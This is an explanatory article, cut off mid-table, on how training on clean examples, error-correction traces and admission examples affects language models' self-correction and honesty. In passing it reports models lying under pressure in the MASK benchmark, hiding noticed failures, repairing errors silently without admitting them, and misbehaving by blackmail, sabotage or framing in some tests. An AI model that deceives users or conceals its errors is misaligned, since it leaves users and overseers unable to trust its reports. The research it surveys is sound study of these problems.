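# Training language models on corrections of their own errors or on clean examples: effects on self-correction and honesty

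## The kinds of training example and the abilities they might teach

A large language model learns to write text from examples. For some years, researchers have tried to get these models to review their answers and fix mistakes. This is called self-correction, or intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was right. A developer can train for it using correct answers alone, errors followed by their corrections, or truthful statements about whether an earlier answer was wrong. These kinds of example may teach different abilities. Training on corrections might produce a model that recognizes and admits its mistakes, or one that only writes better first drafts.

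### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if that probability was 0.01.

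Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text and yields a model that merely continues whatever it is given. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It keeps the same loss, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and changes the text: the developer now picks examples, usually requests paired with good responses, for the model to reproduce. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a practical detail that matters a good deal here. Developers normally leave the request out of the loss, so that the model learns to answer users and doesn't learn to imitate them. This is loss masking, and one formula covers it:

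$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The switch $m_t$ is 1 for a token that counts towards the loss and 0 for a masked one. A masked token stays in $y_{<t}$, so the model still reads it when predicting later tokens but isn't trained to write it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question without a text to copy, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. For a multiplication problem, the program can compare the final number with the true product and return 1 or 0. Such a score defines success, but Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that it usually leaves open whether a model that has failed says so.

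### One problem, three kinds of example

The worked steps below multiply 1234 by 5678. They come from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), in which Wu, Kapur and colleagues planted errors in solutions like this one. Both columns start by multiplying 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, which gives 9872, 8638, 7404 and 6170. The remaining steps shift these products into place and add them.

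| Clean example | Error-correction trace |
|---|---|
| 9872 + 86380 = 96252 | 9872 + 86380 = 106252 |
| | Ah! I made a mistake. |
| | 9872 + 86380 = 96252 |
| 96252 + 740400 = 836652 | 96252 + 740400 = 836652 |
| 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652 | 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652 |

The clean example contains only correct work. The error-correction trace includes a mistake (the leading column adds up to 9, but one line treats it as 10), followed by a note that the line is wrong and a corrected version of the step.

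In an admission example, the user asks whether the model's last answer was right, and the model replies truthfully. Suppose the model had carried 106252 through to the end and answered 7016652. The truthful reply would be "No, my last answer was wrong." Had it answered 7006652, the truthful reply would be "Yes." Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, built a training set on this pattern from 385 factual questions. Each question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, which makes 770 examples. Both kinds are needed because a model could fit a set made up only of wrong answers by replying "No" every time. In these examples, the model only says whether its answer was right and doesn't correct its errors.

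Many corrections never become traces. Suppose a user spots 106252 and changes it to 96252, and the developer stores only the repaired solution. The stored text then matches the clean example in the left-hand column token for token. The loss depends only on the tokens and the mask, so training on this solution has the same effect as training on one that was right from the start. Such data may still be valuable because it concentrates on problems the model gets wrong, but it does not show the model an error or anyone catching one.

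Clean examples also seem to dominate ordinary fine-tuning data. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in eight public datasets. In five general-purpose sets, the median example had none. In two large sets of reasoning text written by other models, the medians were 30 and 170. The count is a crude measure of correction, because "However" often has other uses and reasoning texts are long enough to contain more of these words anyway. Even so, a model fine-tuned only on the general-purpose sets would have been trained on very few correction traces.

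Traces contain mistakes, so without a mask, the trace above would train the model to write the incorrect sum 106252 after "9872 + 86380". Wu and colleagues therefore masked the false line and trained on the remark and the redone step. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, do the same with whole wrong answers, which remain as context for the critique and revision that follow.

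Lambert describes two common masking conventions for conversations, which train the model on either its final reply alone or every reply it gives. With admission examples, the second convention also trains the model to produce the false answers. Li and colleagues chose it on purpose and accepted lower accuracy on such questions, because they wanted the model to admit errors that it would make itself.

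### Own errors and foreign errors

A model's own errors are those sampled from its current version during training. Foreign errors come from a program, a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. The technical terms are on-policy and off-policy, but usage varies. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers reserve "on-policy" for output from exactly the current model, while people who work on preference data also use it for output from, for example, the checkpoint they started with. The strict sense is the useful one here because errors collected before training become foreign as training changes the model.

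The error in the table is foreign because a program inserted it, even though the rest of the solution is the model's own. A model might learn to catch inserted errors and still miss the ones it makes itself. This difference between the errors in training and those in use is a distribution shift. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples largely avoids it, because the errors in those samples are the model's own.

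### Avoiding, noticing, fixing and admitting

In the multiplication example, avoiding the error means writing 96252 the first time. Noticing it means recognizing that 106252 is wrong, fixing it means correcting 106252 to 96252, and admitting it means telling the user that 7016652 was wrong. People often call all of these "self-correction", but a model can have one of these abilities without another.

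Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the harder problems from a grade-school mathematics benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 45 when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 15 of its 148 as wrong and repaired 43. A model can repair more errors than it notices because, when it solves a problem again, it will sometimes get the right answer without recognising that its first answer was wrong. Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model inclined to call everything wrong would score very well, and GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate may overstate its ability to spot errors.

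A model may also notice that something is wrong without being able to tell which step caused it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), relying on earlier work, describes finding the faulty step as the bottleneck, because models can repair an error once someone has pointed to it but cannot reliably find it themselves.

Text that reads as if a model has noticed an error doesn't prove much either. Han and colleagues examined four models that write out long chains of reasoning and found that over 90% of their revisions didn't change whether the answer was right. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was fine-tuned on masked correction traces and then pushed off topic by changes to its internal states. With more traces in the training mix, the model broke off and started again more often, but its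 success rate at correcting itself didn't rise.

Conversely, a model's internal states may contain a sign of an error that doesn't appear in its output. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), simple classifiers could identify likely arithmetic errors from a model's internal states. This shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

### Where honesty comes in

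Of the four abilities, only admitting is a matter of honesty in the strict sense. The distinction between honesty and truthfulness goes back at least to *Truthful AI* (2021). *Representation Engineering* (2023) defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting falsehoods and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from football in which a linesman wrongly signals offside and the referee, who believes him, reports the call. The referee is honest even though what he says is false.

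If a model wrongly answers 7016652 and says "yes" when asked whether the answer is right, it is mistaken if it has not noticed the error and dishonest if it has. Avoiding, noticing and fixing errors all concern the accuracy of the model's work and of its judgment of that work. A developer could improve all three without making the model any more willing to report the errors it notices.

There is some evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a lie, and counts a lie when the model asserts something else under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models differed in many ways besides size, so these correlations aren't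 evidence that scale causes lying, but they do mean that accuracy is a poor measure of honesty.

A model can honestly admit an error only if it has noticed it. But developers normally mark admission examples from an answer key, so the reply is "No" whenever the model's answer is wrong. If the model firmly believes its wrong answer, the example trains it to say something true that it does not believe, which is not honest. Because of this problem, Li and colleagues built two training sets from such questions, one with replies that match the truth and one with replies that match the model's belief.

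A model's silence about an error is harder to classify. Ren and colleagues count only false assertions as lies, so their measure would not count a model as lying if it notices a failure and says nothing, even though it is hiding something. An outsider usually can't tell whether a silent model missed its error or recognized it without saying so, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own results.

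### How researchers measure these abilities

First-attempt accuracy is the share of problems that the model answers correctly before any revision. It measures avoiding. For fixing, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a second attempt and compare. The wrong-to-right rate is the share of all problems that revision repairs, and the right-to-wrong rate is the share that it spoils. Net correction gain is second-attempt accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy. Problems that the model gets right both times appear in both accuracies and cancel, which leaves

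$$\text{net correction gain} = \text{wrong-to-right rate} - \text{right-to-wrong rate}.$$

Before any special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second, a drop of 11.2 points. Its answer went from wrong to right on 4.6% of all the problems and from right to wrong on 15.8%. The model therefore corrected about one in ten of its wrong answers and spoiled about three in ten of its right ones.

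A gain near zero may mean that the model corrects about as many answers as it spoils, or that it has stopped revising. Kumar and colleagues call the second case behaviour collapse, in which a model trained to revise learns instead to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. First-attempt accuracy can rise when this happens, so anyone who looks only at final scores might mistake it for successful self-correction.

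Admitting errors needs its own measures. The disclosure rate is the share of failed attempts in which the model reports the failure. A false admission is a report that a correct answer was wrong.

Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 problems and fail the other 40. The first flags 4 of its failures (10%) and leaves 36 unflagged. The second flags 32 (80%) and leaves 8. If neither flags a correct answer as wrong, a user who relies on every unflagged answer will be right 60 times out of 96 with the first model (about 63%) and 60 times out of 68 with the second (about 88%).

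False admissions reduce that advantage. If the second model also rejected 15 of its 60 correct answers, it would reject 47 answers in total, about a third of them correct. A model that rejected every answer would have a disclosure rate of 100%, but its admissions wouldn't help the user tell correct answers from wrong ones.

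## Theory: what each kind of data can teach in principle

Researchers in imitation learning, where machines learn a task by copying an expert, found the limits of clean examples well before anyone fine-tuned a language model. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of careful driving contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge. A learner that copies the recordings will eventually make a small steering error, end up somewhere the recordings don't cover, and probably steer badly there too.

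### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much such errors can cost. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. Then

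$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Now suppose that the learner has the same error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches by its own actions. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first bound allows 10 units of extra cost, and the second allows 0.1 if $u$ is 1. A learner with this error rate makes 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps, so its expected extra cost is 0.1 if each mistake adds only one unit. A learner that has seen only the expert's situations may get every later step wrong after its first mistake, which can multiply the cost by up to 100. The first bound is somewhat loose, but the quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite a case in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from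 the item before it, and their formula for that case gives about 4.7 expected mistakes at these values.

The better bound depends on $u$ being small, meaning the expert can get back on course within a few steps. If a single mistake can't be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Someone must also supply the right action for situations that only the learner gets into. The comparison also holds $\epsilon$ fixed, although a learner may find it harder to be right 999 times in 1,000 in the odd situations its own mistakes produce.

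In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to its data. When they tested it on a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner never fell off the track.

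Real driving shows the same problem. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained one driving policy on recordings of human driving and two others in simulators, where the policies had to deal with the results of their own steering. Wu and colleagues recount that on a real car, the policy trained only on good trajectories drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. In simulated tests that started the car slightly out of position, this policy settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 cases, while the other two did in all 24. But it predicted the human driver's path on unseen recordings slightly better than they did, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394, so accuracy on expert data is a poor guide to the ability to recover. The simulated teacher also failed to steer back from a bad position unless Goff and colleagues gave it a good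 future position to aim for.

For a language model, the situation is the text so far. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for a model that learns from a teacher's texts. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, the counterpart of DAgger, in which the student model writes text and a teacher model supplies the target for each next token. An error-correction trace is a substitute that needs fewer resources. It puts the learner in a bad situation and shows a way out, but if the error is not the learner's own, the learner might never have got into that situation by itself.

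Later theory weakens the case against clean examples. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that copying recordings can keep the extra cost linear in $T$ under four conditions:

- The training loss is the negative log-probability that language models already use.
- The learner is able in principle to match the expert exactly.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step.
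- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

This loss adds up over a whole recording, so reducing it limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. In effect, $\epsilon$ shrinks as the recordings get longer. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, a learner that can question the expert does no better.

Human writers fail the last condition, because they don't always continue the same text in the same way. With such experts, error again grows quadratically with length in the worst case, although growth can stay linear if mistakes are recoverable. In Foster and colleagues' simplified experiments on language generation, length made little difference to performance, though the results were less clear than in their control tasks. Training on clean examples therefore carries a risk of compounding error, but experiments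 are needed to determine how much this harms language models.

### What the model reads before the correct step

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) raises the objection that masking the loss on the error in a trace might just turn the trace back into a clean example.

Return to the multiplication 1234 × 5678. Let $x$ be the problem with the correct steps so far, $s$ the correct next step (9872 + 86380 = 96252) and $e$ the false version that ends in 106252. The clean example contributes

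$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = -\log P_\theta(s \mid x),$$

and a masked trace without any remark contributes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} = -\log P_\theta(s \mid x, e).$$

Both losses have the same target, but the text before it differs. Lowering the first loss makes the model more likely to write the correct sum immediately, while lowering the second makes it more likely to write the correct sum after a wrong one. The objection would be correct if the developer hid the false line from the model as well as excluding it from the loss, because $e$ would then drop out of the second formula. Wu and colleagues deliberately left the line visible so that the model could learn what errors look like.

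The remark in their traces, $r$, splits the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, e) \; - \; \log P_\theta(s \mid x, e, r).$$

The first term trains the model to flag the error, and the second trains it to fix the error once flagged. In the version that Ye and colleagues consider in their objection, the mask also covers the remark, so training would teach the model to complete a correction already under way but not to start one.

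A stored revision doesn't include $e$, so it trains only $P_\theta(s \mid x)$. The same parameters also determine what the model does after an error, so training on the revision may change that behaviour, but nothing in the example pushes it towards recovery. A trace does, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns to examine the error, because the model can also lower the loss by ignoring $e$ and working out the step again from $x$.

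The best-known use of stored revisions is the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used one language model to make another less harmful. Bai and colleagues gave an assistant trained only to be helpful prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They then told the assistant to criticize each answer according to a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant first recommended an app, but its revised answer said that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.

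The training text joined the original prompt to the revised answer and left out both the draft and the criticism. In the notation above, the model learned $P_\theta(\text{revision} \mid \text{prompt})$, so it learned to write a better first draft. Bai and colleagues intended this, because they used this stage to shift the model's answers before reinforcement learning. Including the criticisms might not have taught the model much about noticing errors, since many were inaccurate or overstated and, with the larger models, rewriting without any criticism worked about as well.

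Anthropic, which developed the method, wrote in January 2026 that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023. Its constitution for the Claude models now explains the reasons behind its principles, and Claude uses it to produce documents, conversations, answers and rankings for training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas in which Claude still drafts each answer and then rewrites it to fit the constitution. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests that offered an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training works better when the answers explain why an action is right, and they combine such answers with synthetic documents and more varied reinforcement learning.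 But the rewritten answers are still clean examples, even when they include reasoning, because they replace the drafts.

### Two strategies with the same reward

Reinforcement learning largely avoids training a model on errors it didn't make, but it can reward correcting an error as much as avoiding one. Suppose a model answers each problem twice and earns 1 point if the second answer is right. It earns the same point whether it corrects a wrong first answer or keeps a right one. If a right first answer also earns a point, the model gets 1 point for correcting itself and 2 for being right both times, so the reward favours getting it right at once.

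Kumar and colleagues argue that a large model can reach the top score on its training problems either by getting its first answers right or by learning to correct them. On new problems, some first answers will be wrong, and only a model that has learned to correct itself can fix them. Because both strategies can earn the same training score, training does not favor the one that carries over to new problems.

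Training may even favor leaving answers alone over learning to correct them. Before self-correction training, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost accuracy when it revised its answers. It could have recovered the whole loss by leaving them unchanged, which requires no ability to recognize an error. Learning to fix wrong answers without changing right ones is harder and improves accuracy more slowly. To counter this, Kumar and colleagues' training method, SCoRe, adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

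### Why ordinary text contains few corrections

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, so it matters how common corrections are in the pretraining data. Ye and colleagues suspect that they are very rare. Someone who notices a mistake while writing an article deletes it, so most published text shows neither the mistake nor its correction.

*CLFEC* (2026) ran three proofreading products on Chinese texts and checked the errors they flagged. Professionally edited texts had about 4 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters, against about 14 in text written by ordinary users. This difference suggests that editing removes many of the errors from which a trace could be made. It supports the scarcity argument only indirectly, because the figures leave out errors the products missed and count surviving errors rather than corrections.

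A model may be trained on an error without its correction, even when the correction has been published. The European Union corrects mistakes in its laws through separate notices and leaves the original publication unchanged. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) points out that a dataset containing the law as first published lacks the correction unless the collector added it. Without the correction, a model is trained on the error as if it were correct.

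The argument applies mainly to finished human prose. Forum discussions, debugging records, and reasoning written by other models can contain mistakes followed by corrections. A model trained on a lot of such text has had far more chances to learn this pattern.

### Repair without admission

A model can learn to fix its errors without mentioning them. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7, given that $n$ leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 but gave the remainder as 1. Told that there might be an error, it wrote the solution out again and reached the right answer, 3, without saying that the first solution was wrong. The reward depended only on the final answer, so admitting the error would not have increased it.

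*Reviser* (2026) describes an extreme case of silent repair, a language model that can move a cursor and delete its own tokens, so a reader of the finished text sees neither the mistake nor the deletion. The model also illustrates distribution shift. The errors in its training data were like wrong tokens copied from nearby text, and when the experimenters planted such a token, versions trained to correct themselves deleted it with a probability of just over 0.5. The probability was 0.05 for a plausible wrong token, only slightly more than for a correct one (0.04).

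Admission examples train the model to reply truthfully when a user asks whether its finished answer was right. If $y$ is that answer, $q$ is the question and $a$ is the reply, the loss is $-\log P_\theta(a \mid x, y, q)$. Neither clean examples nor traces contain this context. In a trace, the model remarks on its error in the middle of the work and corrects it immediately. A model could therefore learn to write "Ah! I made a mistake" between two steps and still defend a wrong answer when a user asks about it.

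### What the arguments predict

The table gives the effects to expect if each kind of training teaches only what its loss or reward directly favours.

| Training | First-attempt accuracy | Repair of own errors | Admission when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples, including stored revisions | Rises | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Traces of foreign errors | May rise, since most steps are correct | Rises only if the errors resemble the model's own | No direct effect |
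| Traces of own errors | May rise, for the same reason | Rises | No direct effect |
| Reward for a correct final answer | Rises | May not rise | No direct effect |
| Admission examples | No direct effect | No direct effect | Rises |

If corrections are scarce in ordinary text, a model without special training should be poor at finding its own errors, and adding examples of corrections to its pretraining data should help. If errors compound, the benefit of learning to recover from them should grow with the number of steps, although Foster and colleagues' results suggest that a good enough imitator might not show this pattern.

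The last column matters most for honesty. If training on traces alone made a model more likely to admit a wrong answer, the model would be generalizing from correcting errors to a situation that the training never covered. These arguments don't rule that out, but they give no reason to expect it.

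## Prompting tests: can a finished model find its own errors?

The easiest way to test whether a finished model can find its own errors is to have it answer a question, ask it to review its answer, and compare the two versions. The model's parameters don't change, so any improvement must come from abilities it already has or from something in the new prompt. Much of the debate since 2023 has been about how to tell these two sources apart.

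### The early gains

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write an answer, write feedback on it, and then rewrite the answer using the feedback. The last two steps could repeat up to four times. On seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

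Mathematics was the exception, with the three models gaining between 0 and 0.2 points on grade-school word problems. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94% of the problems. Since it had solved only 74.8% of them, it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong solutions. Gains rose above 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model.

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that attempts a task, gets a success or failure signal from its environment, turns the signal into written notes and tries again with the notes in its prompt. It beat strong baselines by 22 points on household tasks in a text game, by 20% on questions that require combining several facts, and by up to 11% on Python programming. In tasks like these, the environment can detect failure by checking whether the player has won or the program passes its tests. The results therefore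 show that a model can use feedback about its failures, which is easier than detecting them itself.

### Where the gains came from

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, first reproduced several early gains. To do this, they compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as the two matched. They then removed this check, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with up to two rounds of revision.

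| Model and test | First attempt | Revised, with stopping signal | Revised, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, multi-fact questions | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, multi-fact questions | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

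The stopping signal sets the right-to-wrong rate to zero, because the model never revises a right answer. It also lets lucky guesses count as corrections. The common-sense questions have five options each, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. A program that had two tries at each of those questions, picking at random among the untried options, would correct half of them and raise accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so its large gain is hardly evidence of self-correction.

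Without the signal, the wording of the request can make answers worse. One prompt told the model to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a month of yogurt would cost $75, then reported a mistake in the calculation when given this prompt. This false admission resembles the way some released models give up correct answers when a user objects. More neutral prompts did less harm but still didn't improve accuracy. When the models were asked to verify their answers and explain, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0% for GPT-4-Turbo, and from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds for Llama-2.

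Some of the other early gains came from weak first prompts. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them, while the feedback identified the missing ones. With this feedback, ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the word "all" into the first prompt, a later version of the same model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

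They also tested whether the extra computation could be used better. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate solved 83.0% of the grade-school problems, while sampling nine separate answers and taking the most common one solved 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, extended this criticism to the wider literature, mostly work published up to May 2024. They argue that a fair test starts from the best answer the model can give with the information available, because otherwise the revision may only make up for a needlessly weak first answer. In some *Self-Refine* tasks, for example, the worked examples for the first answer had wrong labels, but those for the revision didn't. The revisions in *Constitutional AI* also fail this test, because the first prompt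 didn't ask for a harmless answer. This is a flaw when measuring self-correction, but it doesn't matter if the aim is to produce training data.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting itself in general tasks under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Revision also worked with reliable outside information, such as the output of a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. In their view, models can usually revise well when given good feedback, and the bottleneck is producing it.

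### The position in 2026

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested newer models on tasks chosen because a second look might help. The models received no correct answers or other outside feedback. Their average accuracy or score rose on every benchmark.

The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Such an assignment can be hard to find, but the model can check one by going through the formula clause by clause. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Gains were smaller on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 13.5% to 20.0%.

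Every model has a positive net correction gain on both of these benchmarks, but the results look very different between the two when the published rates are recalculated as shares of the answers that were initially wrong or right.

| Model | Satisfiability: wrong answers repaired | Satisfiability: right answers spoiled | Last Exam: wrong answers repaired | Last Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
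| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on satisfiability, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On satisfiability, the models repaired at least half of their wrong answers and left nearly all the right ones alone, as one would expect if they could tell the two apart. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose, because so many of its first answers were wrong that even fairly indiscriminate changes could help. The models got few answers right at first, so the percentages of right answers made wrong are based on few questions, but the contrast between the two tasks is too large to be explained by that.

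Stav and colleagues then compared the tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two other language models rated how easy each task's answers were to check. Tasks rated easier to check tended to have larger average gains from revision (a correlation of 0.65), as did tasks rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). But in the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and revision lowered its average score from 0.990 to 0.889.

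Self-correction can still fail when answers are easy to check. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the older methods on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One of their five tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic, and Kamoi and colleagues had named the game as the sort of task where self-correction should work. One round of *Self-Refine* cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on this task from 84.7% to 52.0%. Across the five tasks, the method lowered the average accuracy of three models and raised GPT-4o's from 34% to 36%.

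Some of these losses may not reflect bad judgment. Another method, in which the model writes a checklist for its answer, lowered o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 86.7% to zero. A strong model is unlikely to lose every correct solution by reconsidering it, so it seems more plausible that its answers were no longer in the right format.

Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the task as a general template, with its variables and constraints, before trying again. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 30% to 54% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%. The objection about weak first prompts applies here too, because a clear template might have helped just as much before the first attempt. If so, the model found a better way to solve the problem without finding its error.

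Results are worse for small models. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks of arithmetic, logic and common sense. When a model got a question wrong, they showed the model its faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, with no difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

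Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when shown the correct answer would also fail without it. The argument is reasonable for explaining errors but weaker for noticing them, because a model could recognize that a step is wrong and still write a useless hint. The final attempt also leaves out the old solution, so the model solves the problem again instead of revising its work. Only wrong answers get a second attempt, so the 4.4 points include any gain from a plain retry.

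Much of the apparent dispute therefore arises because the studies tested different settings. Madaan and colleagues reported large gains mainly in style, wording and code, and almost none in mathematics. Huang and colleagues limited their negative claim to reasoning without outside feedback, and accepted that models may judge the tone or safety of a text more reliably than its logic. Kamoi and colleagues agree with Stav and colleagues that revision works best when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem.

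Differences in setting don't fully explain one disagreement. Stav and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 35.3% to 47.0% on the open-ended questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard when it revised its answers without outside feedback. It changed only about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. The 2023 results would have predicted a loss on a reasoning test like this. The newer model may be better at reviewing its work. But the study compared revision only with a single attempt, so sampling several answers and taking a vote might have done better with the same amount of computation.

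### The same error in two places

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui designed Self-Correction Bench to separate these two cases. The benchmark puts the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. For example, if the question is 1 + 1 and the model corrects "The answer is 3" when it comes from the user, the model evidently knows that the answer is 2.

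The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 grade-school problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from real model-written solutions. For each model, Tsui measures how often it reaches the right final answer in each position and calculates

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is accuracy when the error stands in the model's reply and $A_{\text{user}}$ is accuracy when it stands in the user's message. If the model never succeeds in the second case, the blind spot counts as zero. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 1.9% of the errors in its own reply on the grade-school problems and from 65.2% of those in the user's message. Its blind spot there is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%.

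The average across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning was 64.5%. Tsui also tested two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%). Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error came from the user and 42.7% when the error was in its own reply.

When the experimenter added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The table shows the mean accuracy of the 14 models, in percent.

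| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
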